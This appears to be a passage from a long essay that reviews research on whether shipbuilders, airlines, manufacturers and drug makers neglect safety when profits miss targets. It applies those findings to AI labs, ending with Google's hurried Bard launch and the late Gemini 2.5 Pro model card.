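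Sakhartov and Folta showed how easily this could mislead researchers. They simulated 100 firms choosing among five strategies over 30 periods, and ran the simulation 200 times. The firms estimated the payoff of each strategy from past results and always chose the one that looked best after allowing for the cost of switching. None of the firms had a target, but Sakhartov and Folta calculated targets for them using the usual formulas and analyzed the data as Greve's radio study did. They found the same pattern as Greve. Firms changed more as their performance fell, and this effect was stronger above the target than below it.

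This happens because targets and expectations both come from past performance, so they tend to move together. The simulation shows that Greve's results could have come from rational calculation, but not that they did, and Sakhartov and Folta do not claim that it invalidates earlier research. They object that almost nobody had tested for this possibility. Greve and others had argued that rational choice was unlikely in the industries they studied, but Sakhartov and Folta do not consider that argument a substitute for a test. Theresa Lant came closest to testing it in 1992, with players of a marketing game. She found that past targets predicted the players' sales goals better than rational expectations did, but her version of rational choice did not let players learn from their forecasting errors.

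Sakhartov and Folta recommend recording whether a firm had a better option at the time. For a radio station, this could mean estimating the audience for each alternative format. When they added this information to the simulated data and allowed for lasting differences between firms, the false evidence that firms followed targets disappeared. But in a mixed population, where 60 percent of firms followed targets and 40 percent calculated, the method failed to detect the firms that calculated.

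Rational choice can explain part of the shipbuilding result too. A small firm might hold back from expanding after a bad year because it correctly judges that another loss would bankrupt it. Large firms' expansion after bad years is harder to explain this way, but their managers might have concluded that old machinery had caused the low profits.

Releasing a model a week earlier would save an AI lab money and customers, which is the lab's equivalent of a better radio format. After a rival's launch, one lab may skip a safety test because it has calculated this gain, and another may skip the same test in reaction to a missed target. A fine for skipping the test should deter the first lab, while the second might change more if its board stopped rewarding managers for being first.

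### When outsiders bear the loss

A shipbuilder that expands at the wrong time mainly hurts its owners, lenders and workers. If an AI lab skips a test for dangerous abilities, the lab saves time, and much of any resulting harm falls on people outside it. The lab would bear some of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers, but perhaps only a small part.

Caution about money can therefore increase the danger to the public. A small shipbuilder that feared bankruptcy protected itself by buying less machinery. A lab with the same fear could dismiss half of its safety testers, which would reduce its financial risk but increase the risk to everyone else. A study based only on the lab's accounts would count this as a threatened firm taking less risk.

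Managers also get clearer feedback about an unnecessary factory, which shows up in the accounts every year, than about a skipped test. Skipping a test usually has no visible consequences, because the model may well have been harmless anyway, so managers see the weeks they saved and may decide they never needed the test. Airlines are a closer comparison to AI labs than shipbuilders are, because an airline's passengers are exposed to the danger.

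## Airlines: profits, accidents and fleet changes

Researchers have studied for decades whether airlines become less safe when short of money, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, American airlines had more accidents after less profitable years. In another, accidents were most likely when profits were close to target. In a third, less profitable airlines sold more aircraft after a crash than profitable ones did. These findings could all be true if an airline's leaders respond to danger differently from the employees who keep its flights safe each day.

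### More accidents after lean years

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) covers 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose counted an event as an accident if it caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Accidents cost money, so they can cause low profits as well as result from them. Rose therefore compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin.

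An airline whose profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents per flight the next year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It might also reflect good management, which could both raise profits and prevent accidents. To check, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, and the link became stronger and clearer. Airlines had more accidents after years that were less profitable than usual for them, which a permanent difference in management cannot explain.

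The link was strongest among smaller airlines. When Rose compared airlines with their own averages, the estimates implied these changes after a 10-point fall in margin:

| Airline size | Flights per year | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | 32% more | 52% more |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | 20% more | 31% more |
| Large | Over 225,000 | 7% more | 7% fewer |

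The increase in accidents at large airlines could easily be due to chance. Accidents are so rare that even the differences between small and large airlines are uncertain. Those differences are clear for incidents, which are hazards that do not end in an accident, such as two planes flying too close together. Rose had incident data for 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986.

Incident data have a different weakness because airlines have some choice about what to report. If struggling airlines hid some of their incidents, the true link at small airlines would be stronger than the table shows. A profitable large airline that reported its incidents fully would look less safe than it was.

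Rose suggests that large airlines may be able to raise money more easily in a bad year, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, may constrain them more tightly. If small airlines cut maintenance or pilot training to avoid bankruptcy, as small shipbuilders cut machinery, they protected themselves by putting their passengers at greater risk. Rose had no good data on safety spending, so this explanation remains a guess.

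Several later studies support Rose's finding. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found the link again in more recent American data, especially among smaller regional airlines. Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, found fewer accidents at profitable airlines in a sample of 372 airlines from 70 countries. But Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024), in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, list six earlier studies that found a link and four that did not.

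### A peak near the profit target

Madsen (2013), in *Perils and profits*, looked at how far an airline's profits were from a target based on its own recent past. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, the study covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They had 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Accidents were most likely when profits were very close to target, and 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that profits deviated from it in either direction. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

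Madsen thinks a peak in accident risk at the profit target could explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. If an airline exactly on target has a risk of 100, one 10 percent above or below target has a risk of 93, and one 20 percent away has a risk of about 86. A researcher studying mostly airlines above target would see accidents fall as profits rose, while one studying mostly airlines below target would see accidents increase.

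But this does not fully explain Rose's result. Comparing an airline with its own long-run average is much like comparing it with a target based on its past, and most airlines are probably above their average about as often as below it. A symmetrical peak would then produce almost no overall slope, but Rose found a clear one. Rose fitted only a straight line, which could have hidden a peak. Even so, Rose's estimates imply that an airline whose profits have collapsed is more dangerous than usual, while Madsen's imply that it is less dangerous.

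Newer data partly support Madsen. Pérez-Granja and colleagues studied 94 American airlines from 1991 to 2018 and sorted them into four groups by profit margin. These are the expected numbers of accidents per airline in each three-month period:

| Profit margin | Expected accidents |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Medium-low | 0.20 |
| Medium-high | 0.21 |
| High | 0.08 |

The middle groups have the most accidents, as Madsen would predict. But the table counts accidents per airline, not per flight, so the middle groups might contain airlines that fly more. A middling margin is also not necessarily close to target. Pérez-Granja and colleagues summarize Madsen's paper differently, as finding more accidents below target and fewer above it. Madsen reports that accidents peak at the target, and that account is a better guide to what the paper found.

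Madsen told The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) that a company that might just miss a target tends to take a few more risks or act less carefully, largely without realizing it. He does not think that managers near a target deliberately cut safety spending. Postponing some maintenance at an airline, or skipping a test at an AI lab, can make up for a small shortfall but not a large one. An airline slightly above its target could also postpone maintenance to stay above it.

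The pattern supports the prediction that AI labs will be most likely to defer safety work when they are just short of a target, but it suggests that labs just above a target may be nearly as likely to do so. The added risk to any one airline passenger is tiny. Madsen cited an estimate that someone could fly every day for about 35,000 years before dying in an accident. A 7 percent higher risk reduces that to a little over 32,000 years.

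### What airlines did after losing an aircraft

*Safe or Profitable?* (Gaba and Greve, 2019) examines how airlines respond to accidents, particularly whether they sell aircraft that seem less safe. Gaba and Greve explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* that they combined data on airline fleets worldwide with records of "hull losses", accidents that damage an aircraft beyond repair. Replacing aircraft is expensive because an airline may have to sell the old ones at a discount and pay a premium for new ones. Profitable airlines can best afford this, so they might seem the most likely to do it.

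The results were the opposite. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after a hull loss, compared with 29 percent for those with high profits. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, those with low profits were 50 percent more likely to sell aircraft than those with high profits. Less profitable airlines were also more likely to sell when media coverage of their aircraft was at its worst, although coverage had less effect than accidents.

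Gaba and Greve conclude that managers at the weaker airlines put safety first because their companies were already close to failure and they feared another crash could put them out of business. They spent on safety even though they were short of money. A profitable airline can survive a scandal, so its managers react less. On this reading, managers at a weaker airline can prioritize safety even if they don't care more about passengers.

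After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, Gaba and Greve used their findings to predict that few airlines would cancel their orders. The plane's main customers were budget airlines such as Southwest and Ryanair, which were making healthy profits. Even if the prediction proved right, it would be a weak test of the theory, because a profitable, growing airline has other reasons to want new planes.

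Airlines may also sell aircraft after a crash for reasons other than safety. A financially weak airline may lose more passengers than a strong one and need fewer planes, or have more trouble borrowing and need the cash. The link between sales and bad press does not rule this out, since bad press also drives customers away. Nor does a sale necessarily make flying safer. If another airline buys the aircraft, its passengers take on whatever danger there was.

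### Everyday effort and visible decisions

Gaba and Greve accept Rose's main finding that airlines' safety records get worse when profit margins are low. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve offers a way to reconcile the results. The executives who buy and sell aircraft know what a crash could do to the company, while managers further down have budgets to meet and may not see how their savings affect safety. Greve adds that executives may suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere is making flights more dangerous and choose safer aircraft to compensate.

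Everyday safety effort consists of thousands of small choices, such as how thoroughly a mechanic inspects an engine or whether a tired pilot flies, while selling part of a fleet is a visible decision that a few senior people make and have to defend. Suppose an airline is losing money and 40 maintenance managers each cut inspection time by 2 percent. None of them has decided to make the airline less safe, and the executives may not know about the cuts. If a plane then crashes, the same executives might sell ten older aircraft at a loss. The airline would have more accidents, as Rose found, and respond to them more strongly, as Gaba and Greve found.

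Small lapses are common enough to make this plausible. In a later study of near misses, Madsen and colleagues said that airlines learn from accidents but ignore too many of the errors that nearly cause them. Newswise quotes Madsen as saying that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights, and that very few of these errors lead to an accident. Other people or equipment usually prevent one. Managers can therefore mistake a near miss for a success and become complacent, according to a summary by Georgetown University.

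Even serious neglect can go unnoticed for years. Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that an airline saves money as soon as it cuts back on prevention, while any resulting crash comes at an unpredictable later time. A large American airline in Rose's data might have expected about one accident a year. At the early-1980s rate of about three accidents per million flights, a small airline with 50,000 flights a year would expect one roughly every seven years. If its risk rose by a third, it would expect one every five years, and neither its executives nor its passengers could easily tell the difference.

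*Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) provides more direct evidence that financial pressure affects everyday safety. Between 1990 and 2014, a 10 percent rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8 to 9 percent more accidents and serious incidents at American airlines. Fuel prices are a useful measure of financial pressure because they affect good and bad managers alike. The extra accidents could have come from managers cutting corners, or from worried employees making mistakes.

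To distinguish these explanations, Stamolampros used employees' online job reviews and government inspections of airline workplaces. Inspectors found more violations of workplace safety rules when fuel prices rose, and months with more violations also had more accidents. Employee satisfaction had no clear link with accidents. Stamolampros concludes that management decisions are the more likely cause, but the reviews covered only 80 months, and the rules protect workers, not passengers. The link between fuel prices and violations was also statistically significant only with a three-month delay. The violations also don't show who was responsible. A supervisor may have skipped a safety measure on their own initiative, or because the chief executive had ordered every department to save money.

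Timing could also reconcile the findings. Rose and Madsen counted accidents in all years, while Gaba and Greve looked at what airlines did after an accident. A weak airline might neglect safety of every kind until a crash frightens its managers, and then improve everything at once. This explanation fits a 2013 study by Wang, Hofer and Dresner, cited by Pérez-Granja and colleagues, which found that accidents led US airlines to invest more in safety.

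Researchers could test the two explanations by following maintenance and training at weak airlines after a hull loss. If an airline sold its suspect aircraft but kept neglecting maintenance, Greve's distinction between executives and lower managers would look right. If maintenance improved too, timing would be the better explanation. None of these studies tracked fleet sales alongside maintenance and training at the same airlines, so Greve's account is plausible but untested.

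If the distinction applies to AI labs, everyday safety effort would include how long testers get with each model, whether anyone follows up a strange result, and how carefully staff read records of what a model did. Pausing a training run or canceling a release would be a visible decision. A lab in financial trouble might do less everyday safety work but make more of these visible decisions. Its leaders could cancel a release because they feared a disaster, while team managers continued to cut testing time to meet deadlines.

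Outsiders would probably hear about the canceled release first. It would be good evidence that the leaders took a danger seriously, but poor evidence of how carefully the lab ordinarily tests its models. A lab that has never paused anything may still test very carefully. The distinction between leaders' decisions and routine safety work may be less sharp at a lab than at an airline. A lab releases only a few major models a year, and its chief executive may personally decide how long the tests last, while no airline executive decides how long a mechanic spends on each engine.

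### How aviation differs from AI

A regulator sets minimum standards for airlines and checks that they comply. An airline that needs to save money can cut its safety spending only so far before it breaks the rules, though Rose notes that compliance also depends on the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. AI labs mostly write their own safety frameworks and can change them. Madsen expects the link between targets and accidents to be stronger in other industries because aviation is so safe and heavily regulated, but he studied it only in aviation.

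Aviation also has good statistics. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American accidents and keeps detailed records of them, and even privately owned airlines have to disclose their financial results. Researchers can therefore compare accidents per million flights across airlines and decades, but they still disagree about the effect of profits. AI has no equally settled definition of an accident and nothing as simple as a flight to count. A lab may release a handful of models a year, each different from the last, so a good record with earlier models is weaker evidence about the next one than an airline's record is about its next flight.

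The risk of losing passengers to other airlines puts less pressure on an airline to be safe than it might seem. Savage argues that passengers may recognize a notoriously dangerous airline but can hardly tell ordinary ones apart. He cites a study of American crashes between 1960 and 1985, which found that the airline typically lost only about 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand. In Taiwan, airlines lost about 22 percent of their monthly demand for two and a half months on average after a crash. Stamolampros reports estimates that a crash reduced an airline's stock market value by about 1 percent, or about 2.5 percent if the airline seemed to be at fault.

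These modest losses are a problem for Gaba and Greve's explanation, because the average crash does not seem to threaten an airline's survival. But a loss too small to threaten a healthy airline could ruin one that is nearly out of cash, and Savage notes that some airlines with notoriously poor safety records had to shrink or close. Executives may also fear a crash more than the average loss justifies.

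An AI lab's leaders may have less reason than an airline's to think their company's survival depends on safety. A plane crash mostly kills the airline's own customers and crew, and other customers hear about it at once. If a model mainly harmed people who weren't the lab's customers, they couldn't take their business elsewhere, so even a lab close to failure might not respond as the weaker airlines did after losing a plane.

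## Manufacturers and drug makers: spare resources and fading attention

A specialist regulator watches airlines closely, and an airline can't hide a crash. Most firms get less scrutiny, so they have more room to neglect safety when profits disappoint. One study examines whether British manufacturers do this, and whether spare resources prevent it. Another looks at how long drug makers stay careful after something has gone badly wrong.

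### British manufacturers that broke the law

Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, began with 187 privately owned manufacturers that British courts convicted of safety or environmental offenses, mostly safety, between 2008 and 2012. They paired each manufacturer with one in the same industry with similar sales but no conviction that year. They then compared each firm's return on assets in the previous year with two targets: its own average over the two years before that, and its industry's average.

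Minor lapses rarely lead to a conviction. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's national safety regulator, prosecutes only in extreme cases, such as when a violation has killed someone or a firm keeps breaking the rules. In 2017–18, British employers reported 70,062 accidents to the regulator. It issued 11,522 enforcement notices, and courts convicted 493 firms. In the study's data, about 1 firm in 40 had a conviction in any given year.

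Convictions became more likely the further profits were above or below target. The table shows the four coefficients and the increase in the chance of a conviction for each additional 0.1 percentage points between return on assets and the target. The last two columns are a recalculation.

| Profits | Coefficient | Increase quoted in the study | Increase if the chance was 50% | Increase if the chance was 2.5% |
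|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below own past | −9.715 | 0.97 points | 0.39 points | 0.06 points |
| Below industry | −10.279 | 1.03 points | 0.41 points | 0.06 points |
| Above own past | 6.635 | 0.66 points | 0.26 points | 0.04 points |
| Above industry | 12.765 | 1.28 points | 0.51 points | 0.07 points |

The first two coefficients are negative because shortfalls are recorded as negative numbers, so they also mean that convictions increase with distance from the target. Each coefficient comes from a separate model, and all four are statistically significant.

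The quoted increases are too large because Wiengarten and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the 0.1-point change in profit and treated the result as a change in probability. Coefficients in a probit model, which they used, measure movement along a scale that has to be converted into a probability, and the conversion depends on how likely a conviction already was. The increase in probability is largest when that likelihood is 50 percent, the rate in a sample where half the firms have convictions by design. Even then, the true increase is about two-fifths of the quoted one. At 2.5 percent, the rate among ordinary firms, it is about a seventeenth.

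For larger gaps, the coefficients imply effects that are hard to believe. If a firm with a 2.5 percent chance of conviction saw its profits fall 20 points below the industry average, its chance of conviction that year would rise to about 54 percent, all else equal. The firms in this sample that were below their industry's average were below it by even more, about 33 points on average, probably because a few had enormous losses. If the coefficient were right, convicted firms should greatly outnumber the others in this group, but it contained 84 convicted firms and 81 others.

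### Does the result hold up?

The counts are similar whichever way the firms are divided:

| Profits | Convicted firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Above both targets | 65 | 65 |
| Above industry, below own past | 38 | 41 |
| Below industry, above own past | 29 | 33 |
| Below both targets | 55 | 48 |

The counts don't measure how far firms were from their targets, so the convicted firms could have been further away. But the simple correlations, which take distance into account, are almost zero for three of the four gaps. The fourth, for profits below a firm's own past level, is −0.09, a faint sign that firms in decline broke the law more often.

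The large effects appear only after statistical adjustments, one of which is especially doubtful. Like Rose, Wiengarten and colleagues worried that unmeasured differences in management might affect both profits and safety. To correct for this, they predicted whether each firm would be above or below target and added a number based on that prediction to the main model. One input to the prediction was the firm's return on assets, which they had also used to calculate its distance from target. Profit therefore enters the main model twice, directly through the distance from target and indirectly through the added number. This can reveal a real effect hidden in the raw figures or create a false one.

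Wiengarten and colleagues defend the correction on the grounds that it significantly predicted convictions. However, its coefficient ranged from 6 to 18 depending on which profit gap was in the model, which suggests that the effects of the correction and the profit gap were hard to separate. The most useful check would be to run the model without the correction, but they don't clearly report doing so. When they used a different statistical method suited to matched pairs, three of the four effects remained significant, but the effect of a firm beating its own past performance did not.

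In another check, they fit a smooth U-shaped curve instead of two straight lines. The curve rises at both ends, but by its equation convictions are lowest when profits are about 8 points above the firm's own past level, not equal to it. The average firm that beat its past profits did so by about 6 points. This version therefore implies that for many successful firms, higher profits went with fewer convictions, the opposite of the main result.

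The pattern also depends on how many sites a firm has. Among firms with several sites, falling below target had no clear effect, but exceeding it had a strong one. Wiengarten and colleagues suggest that managers at these firms can blame other sites for bad results and take the credit for good ones. This explanation is plausible, but the result was already fragile, and splitting it by number of sites makes it harder to trust.

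The study gives at most modest support to the idea that firms neglect safety as their profits fall below past levels. Its evidence about firms above target is weaker than it appears from the four coefficients.

### Three kinds of spare resources

A factory manager who needs to save money might sell surplus stock before cutting safety spending, so spare resources, or slack, ought to protect workers at a firm below its target. Wiengarten and colleagues looked for three kinds of slack by comparing each firm's sales with its inventory, its number of employees, and its plant and equipment. They counted a firm as having inventory slack, for example, if its sales were low relative to its stock.

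The next table shows how much one standard deviation of extra slack changed the link between distance from target and convictions:

| Extra slack | Below own past | Below industry | Above own past | Above industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 134% weaker | 34% weaker | 306% stronger | No clear effect |
| Labor | No clear effect | 24% weaker | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Capacity | 64% stronger | 10% stronger | 142% weaker | No clear effect |

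A figure such as "134% weaker" means the link reversed, so firms with plenty of surplus stock became less likely to break the law as their performance fell further below its past level. Spare capacity, by contrast, made firms below target more likely to break the law.

Wiengarten and colleagues' explanation is that a struggling firm can sell its stock, or use up materials without buying more, but its idle machines may not suit what customers now want. The firm then can't use the money tied up in them for anything else. The researchers admit that their explanations are "as likely to be wrong as right".

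The capacity measure may also be misleading. A firm whose old machinery has lost most of its book value would seem to use its equipment intensively, while one that had just bought new machines would seem to have slack. The second firm might cut safety spending because it had borrowed heavily to buy the machines. These estimates also come from models with the same doubtful correction, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

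The distinction between useful and useless slack is still a hypothesis worth testing at AI labs. Old chips that can't train the next model resemble the unsuitable machines. A fully tested model held in reserve is more like surplus stock, because the lab could release it to satisfy customers while it continued testing a newer one.

### Overconfidence above target

Successful firms have less need to cut corners, but they may break the law because they fear losing their success. Wiengarten and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which was highly profitable and wanted to become the world's largest carmaker. To do so, it had to sell more diesel cars in the United States, but its engineers doubted that the cars could meet American emissions rules. The company installed devices to cheat the tests.

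Success can also make managers overconfident. By the time the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, BP had been very profitable for a decade and had already had fatal accidents. After an earlier fire at one of its refineries, an observer called the company arrogant and in denial.

Data on slack, or spare resources, were meant to show whether fear of falling profits or overconfidence better explained the manufacturers' lawbreaking. Fearful managers would presumably use up their slack before breaking the law, whereas overconfident ones wouldn't see the need. Among firms above target, slack weakened the link between performance and convictions in only one of six tests. Wiengarten and colleagues therefore favor overconfidence, although they call this explanation a conjecture.

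The evidence for overconfidence is indirect at best, because nobody measured how confident the managers were. A failure to find that slack helps could also just mean that slack was badly measured.

A simpler explanation is that neglecting safety saved money and so could have caused the high profits. The study uses profits from the year before the breach, but Wiengarten and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when managers made the decisions behind it. Suppose a firm stops maintaining its machine guards in 2007, makes an unusually large profit that year, and is convicted in 2008. The data would make it look as if success had made the firm careless, although the carelessness came first. Similarly, an accident that halted production could explain low profits before a conviction.

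The same problem would arise in a study of AI labs. A lab that cut its testing might release models sooner and gain users, then suffer an embarrassing failure. Critics would probably blame the failure on a lab made arrogant by success, even though the success had come partly from the reduced testing. Dated records of how long each model was tested would help show whether the cuts came before or after the success.

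### Why airlines show the opposite pattern

Madsen found that airline accidents were most likely when profits were close to target, which is when these manufacturers were least likely to be convicted. If both results are right, they may differ because the researchers counted different things. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) distinguishes an error, which is a task carried out incorrectly, from a failure, which is a bad outcome. A train driver who speeds has made an error even if the train arrives safely. The paper calls the safe arrival a "spurious success", and a bad outcome despite correct work a "spurious failure".

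An airline accident counts as a failure whatever caused it, but a conviction usually requires both an error and an official who finds out about it, often because of an accident. Accidents could therefore peak when profits are near their target, even if the worst violations happen when profits are far below it. A manager who is slightly short of the target might postpone an inspection, which adds a little risk but would rarely interest a prosecutor, while one facing a huge shortfall might switch off a safety system.

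The chance of getting caught may also vary with profits. A firm that is laying off workers may have more former employees willing to report violations. One that is growing fast may attract inspectors, or have more accidents for them to investigate because it is busier. Wiengarten and colleagues found more convictions among larger firms and say visibility might be the reason. Their matching by sales reduces this problem but can't remove it, because two firms with equal sales may attract very different amounts of attention.

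The U shape may also not be real. The convicted firms closely resemble the others in the raw figures, so this is at least as likely as any of the explanations that try to reconcile the two studies. The evidence from manufacturers doesn't refute Madsen, or the prediction that an AI lab is most likely to defer safety work when it is just short of its target. Random inspections would provide a better test, because they can find violations at firms that have had no accident.

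Labs pose the same difficulty. A published failure, a regulator's fine and a shortened test measure different things, so a lab could do badly on one and well on another. The shortened test is the closest of the three to deferral itself, but also the easiest to keep secret.

### Drug makers after a serious error

An error that outsiders do notice can change a firm's priorities, at least for a while. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that firms swing between safety and goals such as innovation. They developed the theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tested it on every company that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

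Of 146 companies studied, 48 had a serious drug error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, adding a boxed warning (the most prominent kind) to its label, and failing to get a new drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration. Afterward, these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more, and published more articles about new clinical trials. The extra caution declined over time.

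Polidoro writes in *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures*, reposted by Fernando Fischmann (2016), that after a drug caused harm, companies also showed more concern for the safety of their other products. This is good evidence of a wider change in priorities. More trials of the harmful drug alone wouldn't prove that a company's attention had shifted, because a regulator might have demanded them. The fall in patents is harder to interpret, because a company that has just lost a profitable drug may have less money for research.

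Polidoro describes the swing as a shift in the burden of proof. Right after an error, a company won't launch a product until someone has shown that it is safe, but later it launches unless someone shows that the product is unsafe. A similar shift at an AI lab could leave every test in place but greatly reduce the safety team's power. Testers who could once delay a model because they were unsure it was safe would have to demonstrate a danger, perhaps within a few days.

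This is sequential attention over a period of years. Polidoro goes further, telling UT Austin News that not a single data point supported the idea that a company could be equally good at both goals. That may reflect the measures as much as the companies, since patents and trials are rough signs of innovation and safety. A company could also do enough safety work to protect its patients without excelling at it.

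### How long does the caution last?

Neither UT Austin News nor Polidoro's article gives a figure for how quickly caution fades. The drug data cover eight years, so the decline must have begun within that time. In the theory's best-known examples, NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia 17 years later, while BP had a refinery explosion that killed 15 people in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster five years later. But the time between disasters is a poor measure of forgetting, because an organization might lose interest in safety within a year and be lucky for the next ten.

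Caution can fade as the press and public move on, people who remember the error leave the company, investors become impatient, and new executives bring other priorities. A long period without accidents can also make managers feel safe. NASA increased the number and status of its safety staff after Challenger, but avoiding launch delays gradually became more important again.

Liu and Triantis turned this theory into a simulation in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. In their model, attention to safety jumps after an error, and the extra attention then shrinks in proportion to how much of it is left. If it shrank by a twelfth each month, for example, about 35 percent would remain after one year and 12 percent after two. The real rate is unknown, and Liu and Triantis note that it differs among firms.

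Safety knowledge keeps growing for a while after attention to safety has peaked, because people need time to work out what went wrong and change how they work. In the model, a firm may be at its safest when its managers are already losing interest. Managers then see few errors, which seems to confirm that they can turn to other things, and knowledge starts to decline too.

In the simulation, a firm focused on profit also built up more safety knowledge than one focused on safety, because it made more errors to learn from. It had to make those errors first, and they hurt nobody because they were simulated. Errors from a real AI model could hurt people, so the result is a weak argument for releasing models early and learning from what goes wrong. The simulation also uses no new data, so it can't show whether the theory is true, only what follows from it.

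### Does fading caution cause the next error?

A company may become less cautious after an error simply because it has fixed the problem. But Haunschild and colleagues argue that as the focus on safety weakens, other activities grow and lead to new errors. They report that their drug data confirm this theory.

Even so, a rise in errors doesn't necessarily mean that a company has become less careful. Suppose a drug maker launches two drugs in the three years after an error and six in the following three, and each has a 5 percent chance of a serious problem. The expected number of errors triples, from 0.1 to 0.3, although the company is just as careful with each drug. Patients as a whole might still face more danger, but testing each drug more strictly would be only one possible remedy.

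A drug's side effects may not be discovered until years after its approval, so a newly discovered error could result from a decision made before the company's previous error. The evidence that companies' attention shifts toward safety and back is therefore more convincing than the evidence that the shift back causes the next error.

Some industries have also become steadily safer. Dahlin and colleagues report that the risk of dying in a car accident fell by half over 25 years and that the risk of train accidents fell by 70 percent. Over a similar period, the estimated risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350 percent, though part of the increase came from new definitions and better measurement. The researchers credit systematic reporting and analysis of failures for much of the progress in transportation. Learning is harder where outcomes are a poor guide to how well people did the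 job, because careless work often ends well and careful work sometimes ends badly.

By that standard, learning is hard for AI labs, because skipping a test so often seems harmless. They also replace their models much faster than drug makers replace drugs, so they may have to remember a lesson through several launches within a year or two. A lab's testing of the first model after an incident would be weak evidence of lasting change, since caution should be highest then. The amount of time testers get with the third or fourth model would be better evidence, provided the danger still exists.

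## Google, Meta and xAI when they were behind

Google, Meta and xAI have each trailed a rival since 2022. The theory, developed in other industries, predicts that a lab that is behind but has ample slack will tend to defer safety work. The public evidence is mainly launch dates, published test results, leaked messages and former employees' accounts. It is most detailed for Google in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

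### Google after ChatGPT

When ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022, Google had similar technology but no public chatbot. At a staff meeting that December, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to techyes (2022), chief executive Sundar Pichai and research head Jeff Dean replied that Google could match OpenAI's models. They said a chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation, so it had to be more careful than a startup would be. By their account, Google was behind in products rather than technology. A company can close a product gap quickly by shortening its reviews.

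Pichai declared a "code red" the same month. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) describes a large expansion of Google's AI efforts, while executives remained publicly cautious about new AI features. In January 2023, The New York Times reported on an internal slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year. A fast-track process called the "Green Lane" would push staff who checked that technology was fair and ethical to approve AI products sooner. Product teams would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it would take.

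The slides are unusually good evidence because they record Google's intentions before the launches. Google responded to a rival's success by looking for ways to save time in its own approval process, as the theory of problemistic search would predict. It chose to hurry even though it had the money to wait. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, and according to an article reposted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Google's wealth could give it more time for projects that didn't pay off immediately.

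### The objections to Bard

Google asked employees to try its chatbot, Bard, shortly before opening it to the public on March 21, 2023. One called it "a pathological liar", another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving answers could cause serious injury or death. These comments come from *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal and based on interviews with 18 current and former workers. The news site 9to5Google quotes one employee: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch".

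Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled a risk evaluation in which team members had concluded that Bard wasn't ready. In December, Gennai had told colleagues that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Products still had to score 100 percent on child safety, but 80 or 85 percent on fairness might be enough.

Gennai told Bloomberg that the reviewers' concerns had not been suppressed. By this account, Gennai added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it on to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google also said it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles. It publicly described its approach as "bold and responsible", a phrase that Washington Post reporter Gerrit De Vynck traces to a January 2023 company blog post.

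Both accounts may be accurate. A small launch with warnings was safer than putting Bard straight into Google Search, but Google still went ahead over its own reviewers' objections. Judging by the slides, competition was a large part of the reason, which makes this a deferral. Eighteen people are a tiny share of a company with about 190,000 employees, but the evidence for the change of policy doesn't depend on the critics, because the slides came from management.

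An ordinary business calculation could also explain the change. ChatGPT had shown that millions of people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, so Google might reasonably have concluded that the risk to its reputation was smaller than it had thought. But in February, after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about a space telescope, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still launched Bard six weeks later, perhaps because executives calculated that investors would punish further delay even more.

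### A late model card for a leading model

Google's next well-known lapse came when it was no longer clearly behind. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, which immediately ranked first on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results, with the release. It published one 22 days later, on April 16, but experts told TechCrunch that the card contained too little detail to judge the model's risks. Google published a fuller version on April 28.

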